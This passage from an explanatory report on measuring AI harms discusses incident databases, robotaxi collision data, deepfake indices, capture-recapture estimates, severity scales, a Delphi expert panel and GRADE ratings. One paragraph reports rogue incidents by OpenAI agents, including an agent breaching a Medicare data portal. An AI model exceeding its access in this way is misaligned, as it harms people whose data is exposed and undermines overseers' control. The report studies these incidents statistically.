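The AIID therefore gave the researchers almost no information about the phase, which they could get from the collision reports. The two sources diverged after October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi reportedly dragged a pedestrian and Cruise suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but the AIID count was somewhat higher in the following six months than in the previous six, because journalists covered the story heavily.

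The comparison probably makes the AIID look worse than it is. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. This put those months in a phase that the collision series never entered, so agreement was impossible. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about a third of the time, against roughly a fifth by chance, which would give a kappa of about 0.15, still a poor result. Abraham and colleagues also give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. If the comparison ran to January 2026, the last 11 months may have counted as incident-free only because the AIID data had ended.

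The two series also differ in scope. The state's reports cover collisions in California, while the AIID incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software faults. One AIID incident concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance, and another the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. We should not expect the number of such incidents to rise and fall with California's collisions.

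Small numbers weaken the correlation further. The state received 793 collision reports, or about ten a month, while the AIID averaged less than one incident a month. If every collision had the same 9% chance of entering the AIID, and monthly collisions had a standard deviation of about 5, the correlation would be only about 0.45, even without media bias. The observed correlation was 0.123, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.33, so it is probably lower than random omissions alone would produce.

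The mileage reports let us calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which is 1.67 incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues compare this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but advise caution. We would avoid the comparison altogether, because the 39 incidents include only those that reached the news, and some happened outside California. At ten collisions a month, the state's own reports would give a rate of about 20 per million miles. That rate is not comparable with the human figure either, because companies must report minor collisions that human drivers would not report to the police.

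The incident rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The 95% interval for the change over the four years runs from a fall of about 3.1 incidents per million miles to a rise of about 0.9. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that growing deployment, not growing risk, accounts for the number of incidents. Their explanation is plausible, but the data also fit a constant rate or one that rose by half.

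### Can experts read the counts better?

Abraham and colleagues accept that their statistical methods fail when applied to the AIID alone. They propose having a panel of experts interpret the incidents instead, as epidemiologists do when case counts are incomplete. Experts know where companies operate and can read the reports behind each entry. In the summary of their conference paper, they claim that expert interpretation "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

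To show this, they removed incidents involving Teslas, which had human supervision, and focused on California. They identified three turning points from the reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival, shown by a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They say two of these match important shifts in the collision record, presumably the shifts of December 2021 and August 2023.

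This is weak evidence that expert reading works. The two matches are off by six months and two months, and about three quarters of all months between January 2019 and February 2025 lie within six months of one of the five shifts. Two dates picked at random would both be that close more than half the time. The readers had also already analysed the collision data, so they may have known what to look for. A fair test would give the AIID entries to experts who had not seen the state's records, ask them to date any shifts, and count their false alarms as well as their successes.

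The reading also assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and therefore that changes in incident counts come from changes in mileage. This may usually be true, but the assumption makes it impossible to detect a decline in safety from the counts. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

Expert knowledge is more useful for estimating a missing factor. Anyone who knew that Cruise had stopped driving in October 2023 would not have mistaken the extra news stories for extra Cruise collisions. Experts could also estimate how many companies use a hiring tool, or which months had unusual press coverage. They should give these estimates as ranges, so that others can recalculate the harm rate.

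### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

No authority counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues built a substitute measure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can "star" projects they like. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. They then used a regression model to predict the number of deepfake incidents each month from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. They called the difference between the actual and predicted numbers "excess risk".

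The AIID contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The monthly average was 0.2 or 0.3 until early 2022 and 6.5 afterwards. Excess risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months, so the researchers classified deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated.

Stars measure programmers' interest in certain tools, not how many deepfakes are made or how many people see them. Someone can star a project and never use it, or make thousands of images with a commercial product that has no stars. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour, none of which would affect the index. Abraham and colleagues say that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure.

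They tried half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months and found a shift in late 2021 or early 2022 each time, so the result does not depend on how quickly stars lose weight. This test cannot show whether using stars is justified, because every version uses them.

The label is less stable than the shift. In a version with finer time periods, February to September 2025 had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period, but almost no excess risk. Under the six-phase rules, this period counts as "rare and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents per unit of tool availability had returned to their baseline, but their model does not show this. Its predictions include a rising time trend, so an excess near zero means only that incidents were close to that trend.

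Their analysis of policies would need even more data. They report that risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules on deepfakes in August 2020. At the average rates for that time, the three months before and after the change would together have contained one or two incidents. That is too few to show whether a policy worked, even if a test on the model's output gives p = 0.002. We can be confident that the AIID recorded far more deepfake incidents after early 2022, but not that each deepfake became more likely to cause harm.

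### Choosing a denominator

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), Santoro, who advised the project, considers what to count when AI assists in medical care. One possible denominator is the number of outputs (risk scores, predictions or warnings), although a single hospital stay can generate hundreds that nobody reads. Another is the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation. This is closer to the moment when AI affects care, but most electronic records do not mark such decisions. The number of patient encounters in which any AI system was active is easier to estimate, but it counts trivial and decisive uses equally.

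The choice can reverse a comparison. Imagine two hospitals that each record ten harms in a year.

| | AI outputs | AI-assisted decisions | Outputs per harm | Decisions per harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Hospital B | 200,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |

Hospital A looks five times safer per output, but Hospital B looks twice as safe per decision. A may look safer per output only because its software produces many unnecessary warnings. Decisions are the better denominator for most questions about patient safety, because outputs that nobody uses should not make a system look safer. A patient who wants to know the risk of a hospital visit would need harms per encounter.

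Finding out how many of the harms AI caused requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care, as Santoro points out. Even a perfectly measured rate is not enough. Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, because the average can be acceptable even when the rate in one group is high. To calculate these rates, the denominator must be broken down the same way. If 20% of the harms fall on a group, that is worrying when the group makes up 5% of patients, but not when it makes up 30%.

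### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, can use two lists of incidents to estimate how many are on neither. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents and share *m*, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

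Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 are on both. The second list includes 12 / 60 = 20% of the incidents on the first. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.2 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so 112 would be on neither.

This works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor break this assumption because both depend heavily on the news. Suppose that 1,000 harms occur, 100 of them reach the news, and each database picks up 60 of those 100 at random. About 36 will be on both lists, and the formula gives

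60 × 60 / 36 = 100

The estimate is correct for harms in the news but leaves out the other 900. When lists draw on the same sources, as these do, the estimate is at best a rough minimum. Missed matches have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If the analyst fails to recognize half of the 36 shared incidents, the estimate doubles from 100 to 200.

A better second list would come from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims, hospital records or complaints to a regulator. The two lists would still not be fully independent, because the worst cases tend to appear in both. Analysts can reduce this problem by estimating serious and minor harms separately.

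### Treating reports as signals

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but regulators rarely know what share of cases is reported, and a report does not prove that the drug was responsible. Specialists in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines already in use, therefore treat these reports as signals that something may need investigation, not as rates.

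One way to find a signal is to look for a product with an unusually high share of reports about one problem. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 complaints, of which 12 concern delusions, while all other chatbots together have 1,000 complaints, of which 30 concern delusions. The proportional reporting ratio is

(12 / 100) / (30 / 1,000) = 4

This partly solves the problem of missing exposure, because we would expect a popular chatbot to get more complaints of every kind. Analysts often investigate when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases. But a ratio of 4 does not mean that the chatbot is four times as dangerous. If the company fixed a billing fault that had caused 50 of the other complaints, the ratio would rise to 8 with no change in delusions. A widely publicized lawsuit could also raise it by prompting people to report experiences they otherwise wouldn't have.

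AI incident records can help researchers choose what to study. Booth reports that in 2025 the AIID category that includes chatbot-related delusions grew, while recorded incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell. The growth is a good reason to study delusions among chatbot users, with a comparison group and a known number of users. Discrimination incidents may have fallen only because journalists moved on to other stories, so the drop is a poor reason to stop studying discrimination.

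### Two counts from autumn 2026

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Like a damaging admission in a model card, this is strong evidence that the misbehaviour happened, but it does not provide a rate. Nineteen cases would be about one in 53,000 if the agents had carried out a million tasks, or about one in 53 million if they had carried out a billion. Either figure would leave out cases that OpenAI did not notice or chose not to publish.

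Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, but later cases may have taken time to emerge, so the drop does not show that the agents behaved better afterwards. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. Similarly, a company with no published cases may only be less open, so its agents are not necessarily safer.

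*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily number rose about eightfold or more. Although two factors in the decomposition are unknown, we can still estimate how much of the rise came from more breaches. The number of organizations with data to steal cannot have grown eightfold in six months. Better reporting could explain the whole rise only if organizations had reported no more than about an eighth of their breaches in the spring. If they had reported half, complete reporting would only have doubled the count, so breaches must have risen at least about fourfold.

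Breaches therefore probably did become much more common. The main doubt is whether each report represents a separate attack, because one breach at a shared supplier could lead hundreds of its customers to file reports. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count does not show how many would have happened without it.

### What companies must report

Mandatory reporting could supply better numerators, and denominators if the rules require them. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must notify national authorities of serious incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Santoro, writing that April, had expected the reporting duty to take effect in August. *Article 113*, the Act's amended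 timetable, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but delays the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out their providers' duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first group includes AI used in hiring and credit assessment. Until then, the Article 73 duty covers little in practice.

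The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were not delayed, according to the National Law Review. Companies with the largest models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The United States had no general federal requirement to report AI incidents in June 2026, when McGregor described a new bill, H.R. 9333, that could lead to one. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but only the most serious cases qualify. Santoro says New York and Colorado are also enacting reporting requirements in 2026, but doesn't say when companies must start to comply.

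These rules mostly collect incident counts without the amount of use needed to calculate rates. An SB 53 report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved a model in internal use. It does not have to say how often people used the model. According to the certification company AI CERTs, the EU's draft template for Article 73 covers the system's identity, the timeline, the severity of the outcome and the steps taken in response. AI CERTs mentions no field for the amount of use. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles are the exception among those discussed here, because they require reports of both collisions and miles driven.

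The European Commission could improve on this. By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after their release, with a voluntary template (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It could use the template to ask companies for the number of uses in each reporting period, in a unit that fits the harm, such as applicants screened or clinical decisions assisted. It could also ask how they look for incidents, since a company that searches its logs will find more incidents than one that waits for complaints.

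## Severity, rare disasters and expert judgment

Even an accurate rate doesn't measure how much damage each case does. Expected harm accounts for both frequency and damage by multiplying the probability of an event by the damage it would cause. A rarer harm can therefore rank above a more common one, as with these two invented harms from AI in banking.

| | Wrong advice from a chatbot | AI-assisted attack that shuts down a payment system |
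|---|---|---|
| Expected cases per year | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Loss per case | $20 | $1 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $2 million | $10 million |

Wrong advice is ten million times as frequent, but the attack has five times the expected loss. This would rarely be visible in incident records, because 99 years out of 100 have no attack. The ranking also depends on a probability that is very hard to measure. If the chance of an attack were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, its expected loss would be only $1 million, and the chatbot's wrong advice would rank higher.

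### How the MIT tracker scores severity

Few harms have a price, so analysts often use a severity scale. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from the AIID and originally scored each one from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten kinds of harm. These are injury or death, financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure or the environment, toxic content, discrimination, and violations of privacy, civil rights or democratic norms. The table shows the scale for three of the ten, in a version that the research group MIT FutureTech published for a survey of experts.

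| Score | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2, minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
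| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) uses a language model to assign the scores. The model first summarizes the reports on an incident and lists the harms. In a separate step, it scores each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. It also writes a short reason for each score so that people can trace mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a score one or two points away from a person's. The harm categories come from a framework by CSET, which considers tangible harm easier to identify. Consistent with this, disagreements were more common for qualitative harms.

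The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal check. Two reviewers independently scored ten incidents on all ten harms. Their agreement was only 0.31, conventionally labeled "fair", on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Several models agreed at least that well with the scores the reviewers settled on after discussing their differences.

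Matching the reviewers is an easy standard to meet, and the comparison probably favours the models. Reviewers working separately each make their own mistakes, and discussion removes some of these from the agreed scores. A model as error-prone as one reviewer could therefore match the agreed scores more closely than the reviewers matched each other. Comparing the model with each reviewer's original scores would be fairer. People seem to agree more on simpler decisions. When Mengesha and colleagues had people judge whether incidents matched a precise question, the average kappa between two people was 0.56 for injuries from autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots.

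The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now covers 13 kinds of harm, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It still scores one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. In an earlier summary of the tracker's results, only one incident had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Such a low count is to be expected, because data centres cause most of their environmental damage gradually, through the electricity they use.

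### Why averaging the scores goes wrong

Severity scores are ordinal, so they give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm. Averages can mislead even within one kind of harm. Suppose three incidents of one type of AI fraud score 3, 3 and 3 for financial loss, and three of another type score 1, 2 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.67, so the first type looks worse. But its incidents cost at most $300 million altogether, while one incident of the second type costs at least $100 billion.

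The numbers are arbitrary. If the top level were numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the levels would stay the same, but the second average would rise to 4.33 and overtake the first. In the financial column, each level covers losses about a hundred times larger than the last, so averaging the scores gives far too little weight to rare disasters. The steps in the physical column are uneven, since level 3 stops at 99 casualties and level 4 at a million deaths.

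Reporting the share of incidents at each level is safer. If one harm has a larger share of its incidents at or above every level than another harm does, it will have the higher average however we number the levels. In the fraud example, the first type has more incidents at level 3 or above and the second has more at level 4 or above, so we cannot rank them from the scores alone.

*AI Harmonics* proposes to rank harms without assuming any distances. Its main example ranks the groups that AI harms instead of scoring the damage, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. For each type of harm, it finds the share of cases that affect each group and plots the groups' ranks against the cumulative share. The index, AIH, is the area under this curve. With *M* groups and a share *f*ₖ of cases at rank *k*, the area is

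AIH = Σ *f*ₖ × (*k* − ½) / *M* = (average rank − ½) / *M*

AIH is therefore just the average rank on a different scale. It treats the step from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to the step from rank 8 to rank 9, which is the assumption it was meant to avoid.

Political and economic harms had the highest AIH, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of 8.15 out of nine. They came first largely because the chosen order of groups puts government and the general public at the top. The order of harms barely changed when the researchers swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, but when they allowed any order of groups, the AIH for political and economic harms could range from 0.13 to 0.86. The method may be useful to people who already agree on whose suffering matters most, but it cannot determine how the groups should be ranked.

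Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, applied AIH to severity scores for 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, along with new indices of how concentrated the scores are. For direct harm, AIH ranked malicious content first and environmental harm last, while the new indices reversed those two positions.

The reversal happens because the new indices measure whether incidents cluster at a few severity levels, whether those levels are high or low. One of the indices would reach 0.462 if every incident had the same score, and environmental harm reached 0.461 because nearly all of its incidents were negligible. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not indicate greater severity, but suggest that it may help identify harms that need more attention. With these data, a high value mostly identifies harms that the tracker hardly ever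 found.

### What no recorded cases can show

For some harms, there are no incidents to score. Suppose that a company runs *n* independent tests of an AI system and sees no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution:

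(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests. At that rate, a chatbot that answers ten million similar questions a day would give 30,000 harmful answers. The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples. With ten clean tests, it gives a limit of 30%, but the exact limit is 26%.

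The true rate may be far lower than the limit, which is not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when regulators apply the rule to side effects that doctors first report after a drug's approval, those effects can look more frequent than they are. For example, if a trial of 3,000 patients had no cases, the rule gives a limit of one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million.

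The rule can also make an AI system look much safer than it is, because it assumes every test has the same chance of revealing the harm. That assumption fails if the system changes between tests. Suppose a company ran 3,000 clean tests, but 2,900 were on an older version. If the update could have changed the relevant behaviour, only the 100 tests on the new version count, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. The same problem arises if the company gives an unchanged model new tools or a new kind of user.

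Similar tests also provide less evidence. If 1,000 prompts are minor variations on ten questions, and the variations of each question succeed or fail together, they amount to only ten tests. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, because they may have missed cases. If a monitor detects only a fifth of harmful answers, the limit rises to 15 / *n*. A limit from ordinary questions doesn't apply to attackers, who search for questions that produce harmful answers.

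Researchers are developing ways to estimate rare bad behaviour from small tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each question leads to a particular bad behaviour. The highest probabilities grow predictably as they try more questions, so they can forecast the results of asking up to a thousand times as many. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the safer version would produce the same harmful outputs. It finds that many of these outputs are too rare to show up in ordinary tests but would still occur at the scale of real use.

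These methods work for behaviour that researchers can define and produce in a laboratory, but they cannot estimate the chance that AI leads to a war or the collapse of a government. For disasters on that scale, each year is more like a single trial. Four years without an AI disaster that killed a million people would be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 53%, even if AI had not changed in that time. That record is too short to be reassuring, but it is not evidence that the chance is high.

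### What the Delphi panel estimated

When there are too few cases to count, researchers can ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of their 272 experts completed all three. The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

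For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. Under "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the figures for the five risks with the highest average severity.

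| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

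The severity ranking averages ordinal scores, so it has the problem described above. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe gives a different order. AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals, is not among the top five for average severity, but it had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, well above the chance for false information.

The estimates for individual risks also don't show that some catastrophe is almost certain, because the risks overlap and the same event could count under several of them. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

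### What counted as a catastrophe

Any one of three outcomes counted as a catastrophe: more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or "authoritarian lock-in". According to MIT FutureTech, the experts were to use the highest level that applied when several kinds of harm were possible. The easiest threshold to reach therefore matters most, and for many risks that is probably the financial one. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations. By that standard, a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $10 trillion, which is a hundred times the financial threshold.

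Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The "severe" level still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They also class election interference as a "minor" harm, the same level as severe injuries.

The question also did not specify whether the $100 billion threshold applied to one event or to the total over five years. One panelist considered annual losses from discrimination, and $20 billion a year would reach the threshold by 2030. Another asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would occur if the same job were done without AI. If a biased medical formula replaces an equally biased doctor, the first approach could count hundreds of deaths and the second none.

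The scale may also explain why overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the experts' main concerns. The study defines overreliance to include emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the ten kinds of harm covers these well. The MIT tracker has since added psychological harm, which would cover them better. The two rankings also come from different groups, since all the experts could name overreliance as a concern but not all of them rated its severity.

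### Much lower figures from forecasters

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million. They also did not count financial loss alone as a catastrophe.

The difference in thresholds could explain much of the gap, so the two sets of figures could be compatible. If the chance of a disaster were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, roughly as it is in records of wars, a disaster 800 times as large would be about 28 times less likely. That would turn a 10% chance into 0.35%. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow this pattern.

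Some real disagreement probably remains. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) do. They also report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is weak support, since an estimate of 10% would meet this standard even if the true chance were 1%.

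### When a panel is more than a vote

Asking 272 people does not by itself make an answer reliable. A panel's average is better evidence if its members have partly independent information and a record of good predictions, and if the researchers report how much the members disagree.

Experts' judgments are most independent in the first round of a Delphi study. Later rounds let experts correct misunderstandings and learn from good arguments, but they can also spread a persuasive mistake. Anonymity helps because nobody has to defer to a famous name. Even in the first round, experts may have read the same reports and worked in the same small field. If the errors of the 120 people who rated dangerous capabilities had a correlation of 0.2, their average would be about as precise as that of five independent experts. The 95% intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different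 sample of similar experts. They do not account for errors that all these experts might share.

Forecasters are calibrated if about 10% of the events to which they give a 10% chance actually happen. Researchers can check this with questions that resolve soon or whose answers they already know. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on such questions. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because the risks are technical, and accept that specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. Poor performance on short-term questions would be a reason to doubt someone's forecasts of catastrophes, although good performance would not prove that they can predict them.

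The panel's forecasts can be partly tested in 2030. If they are right and business as usual continues, we should expect at least two of the 24 risks to have reached the catastrophic level by then (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1). This expected number doesn't depend on how strongly the risks are related. If none had reached that level, the forecasts would look too high, though this would be less surprising if the risks tend to occur together. It will be hard to judge whether some levels, such as "global breakdown of truth and trust", have been reached.

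The format of the question may have pushed the figures up. People asked to spread probability over a list of options tend to give each a similar share. An expert with no idea how severe a harm would be might therefore give each of the five levels, including catastrophe, a 20% chance. Asking some experts only for the chance of a catastrophe would show how much the format affects the estimates.

An average can also hide very different opinions. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel where everyone puts the chance at about 20%, or from one where 80% of the experts put it at 5% and the other 20% put it at 87.5%. A government might respond to the first panel by preparing for a moderate risk, and to the second by finding out what the worried minority knows. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, so a brief should show the spread as well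 as the average.

### Should policymakers use these numbers?

The best argument for using them is that governments have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. A minister who spends nothing on a risk is already treating it as small, and an explicit estimate at least lets others challenge the assumption. Rough numbers can be enough. Suppose that a safety measure costs $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $100 billion loss by a tenth. If the chance is *p*, the expected benefit is

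0.1 × *p* × $100 billion = *p* × $10 billion

The measure is worth its cost if *p* is above 0.2%. At the panel's estimate of 10%, the benefit is $1 billion. Even if the panel overestimated the chance thirtyfold, the benefit would be about $33 million. If the measure cost $200 million, *p* would have to be above 2%, so the choice would depend much more on the panel's accuracy.

The best argument against using the panel's estimates is that they look like measurements. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite guidelines for dam safety. Engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures of similar ones. The panel had no comparable record for most of its risks, and its definition of "catastrophe" included outcomes that dam guidelines don't cover. Readers can also give small differences too much weight.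 Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, list three top risks that match the panel's, although the panel's fourth risk scored only 0.02 points below the third on a five-point scale.

The estimates can help decide which risks to investigate and whether a cheap precaution is worthwhile, but they are too uncertain to justify an expensive policy that would not be worth its cost if the true chance were a tenth as large. The panel did not assess which specific measures would work, so the one-tenth reduction in the example would need its own evidence.

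Any quotation of the figures should include the definition of catastrophe. A brief on weapons and cyberattacks could say, "In late 2025, specialists who rated this risk put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards at 21% on average. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to society. The specialists disagreed widely, and nobody has tested how accurate their forecasts are."

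## Rating how certain the evidence is

Readers need to know both the estimate and how far to trust it. A 21% chance of catastrophe deserves more weight if it comes from a long record of similar events than if it comes from a panel whose forecasts nobody has tested.

Certainty of evidence is how confident we can be that an estimate is close to the truth, which is separate from the size of the effect. In the invented experiment on 200,000 students, the chatbot feature lowered test scores by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.029. If the experiment was well run, this is high-certainty evidence of a tiny harm. Estimates of the harm from AI catastrophes are enormous but have low certainty.

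Evidence can be uncertain even when authors agree, as the 53 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use showed. It can also be uncertain when the confidence interval is narrow. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* treats the width of the interval as only one of several considerations. A survey of a million people who all read the same magazine would have a very narrow interval and could still be badly wrong about everyone else.

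A rating also needs a precise claim. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure we are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. If schools consider a loss smaller than 0.05 unimportant, we could be highly certain that the loss in the student experiment is above zero and just as certain that it is below 0.05. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats choosing the target of the rating as a separate step.

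### How GRADE works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used rating system in medicine. Cochrane expects all its reviews to use it, in these steps:

1. Choose one outcome. An AI tutor might have moderate-certainty evidence on examination scores and very low-certainty evidence on cheating, so each outcome gets its own rating.
2. Set the starting level. Randomized trials start at high. Other studies start at low, because people who choose to use a product may differ from those who don't in ways that researchers cannot fully adjust for.
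3. Look for reasons to lower the rating, by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one.
4. Look for reasons to raise it, which usually apply only to non-randomized studies.
5. Report the final level (high, moderate, low or very low) with the reason for each change.

| Reason to lower the rating | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Whether flaws in the studies could have distorted their results |
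| Inconsistency | Whether results differ widely and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | Whether the people, products, comparisons and outcomes studied match the claim |
| Imprecision | Whether the interval is so wide that the effect could be either important or trivial |
| Publication bias | Whether studies with unwelcome results probably went unpublished |

A large effect can be a reason to raise a rating. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests considering raising it one level if a risk at least doubles or halves, and two levels if it changes more than fivefold, because hidden differences between groups rarely explain effects that large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating one level.

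Another reason to rate evidence as more certain is a dose-response gradient, where more exposure goes with more harm. A gradient can mislead, though. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. A study that finds more loneliness among heavier chatbot users has the same problem if lonely people use chatbots more.

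Reviewers can also raise a rating if any remaining bias would have hidden the effect. Suppose chatbot users had more friends than non-users at the start of a study but became lonelier by the end. Their initial advantage would, if anything, make the study underestimate the harm.

The definitions below follow *Comparative effectiveness of antihypertensive medication for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, and the standard wording follows *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*.

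| Level | The true effect | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Is close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | Is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | May be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | Is probably substantially different | "very uncertain" |

For example, the trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone was randomized, so its rating starts at high. Blind scoring of the tests removes one major source of bias, and with only one trial, results can't be inconsistent across trials. But the interval of 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations includes trivial gains, so we would lower the rating to moderate for imprecision. For a claim about schools in richer countries, we would lower it again, to low, for indirectness, though the estimated gain would still be 0.26 standard deviations.

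### Qualitative findings

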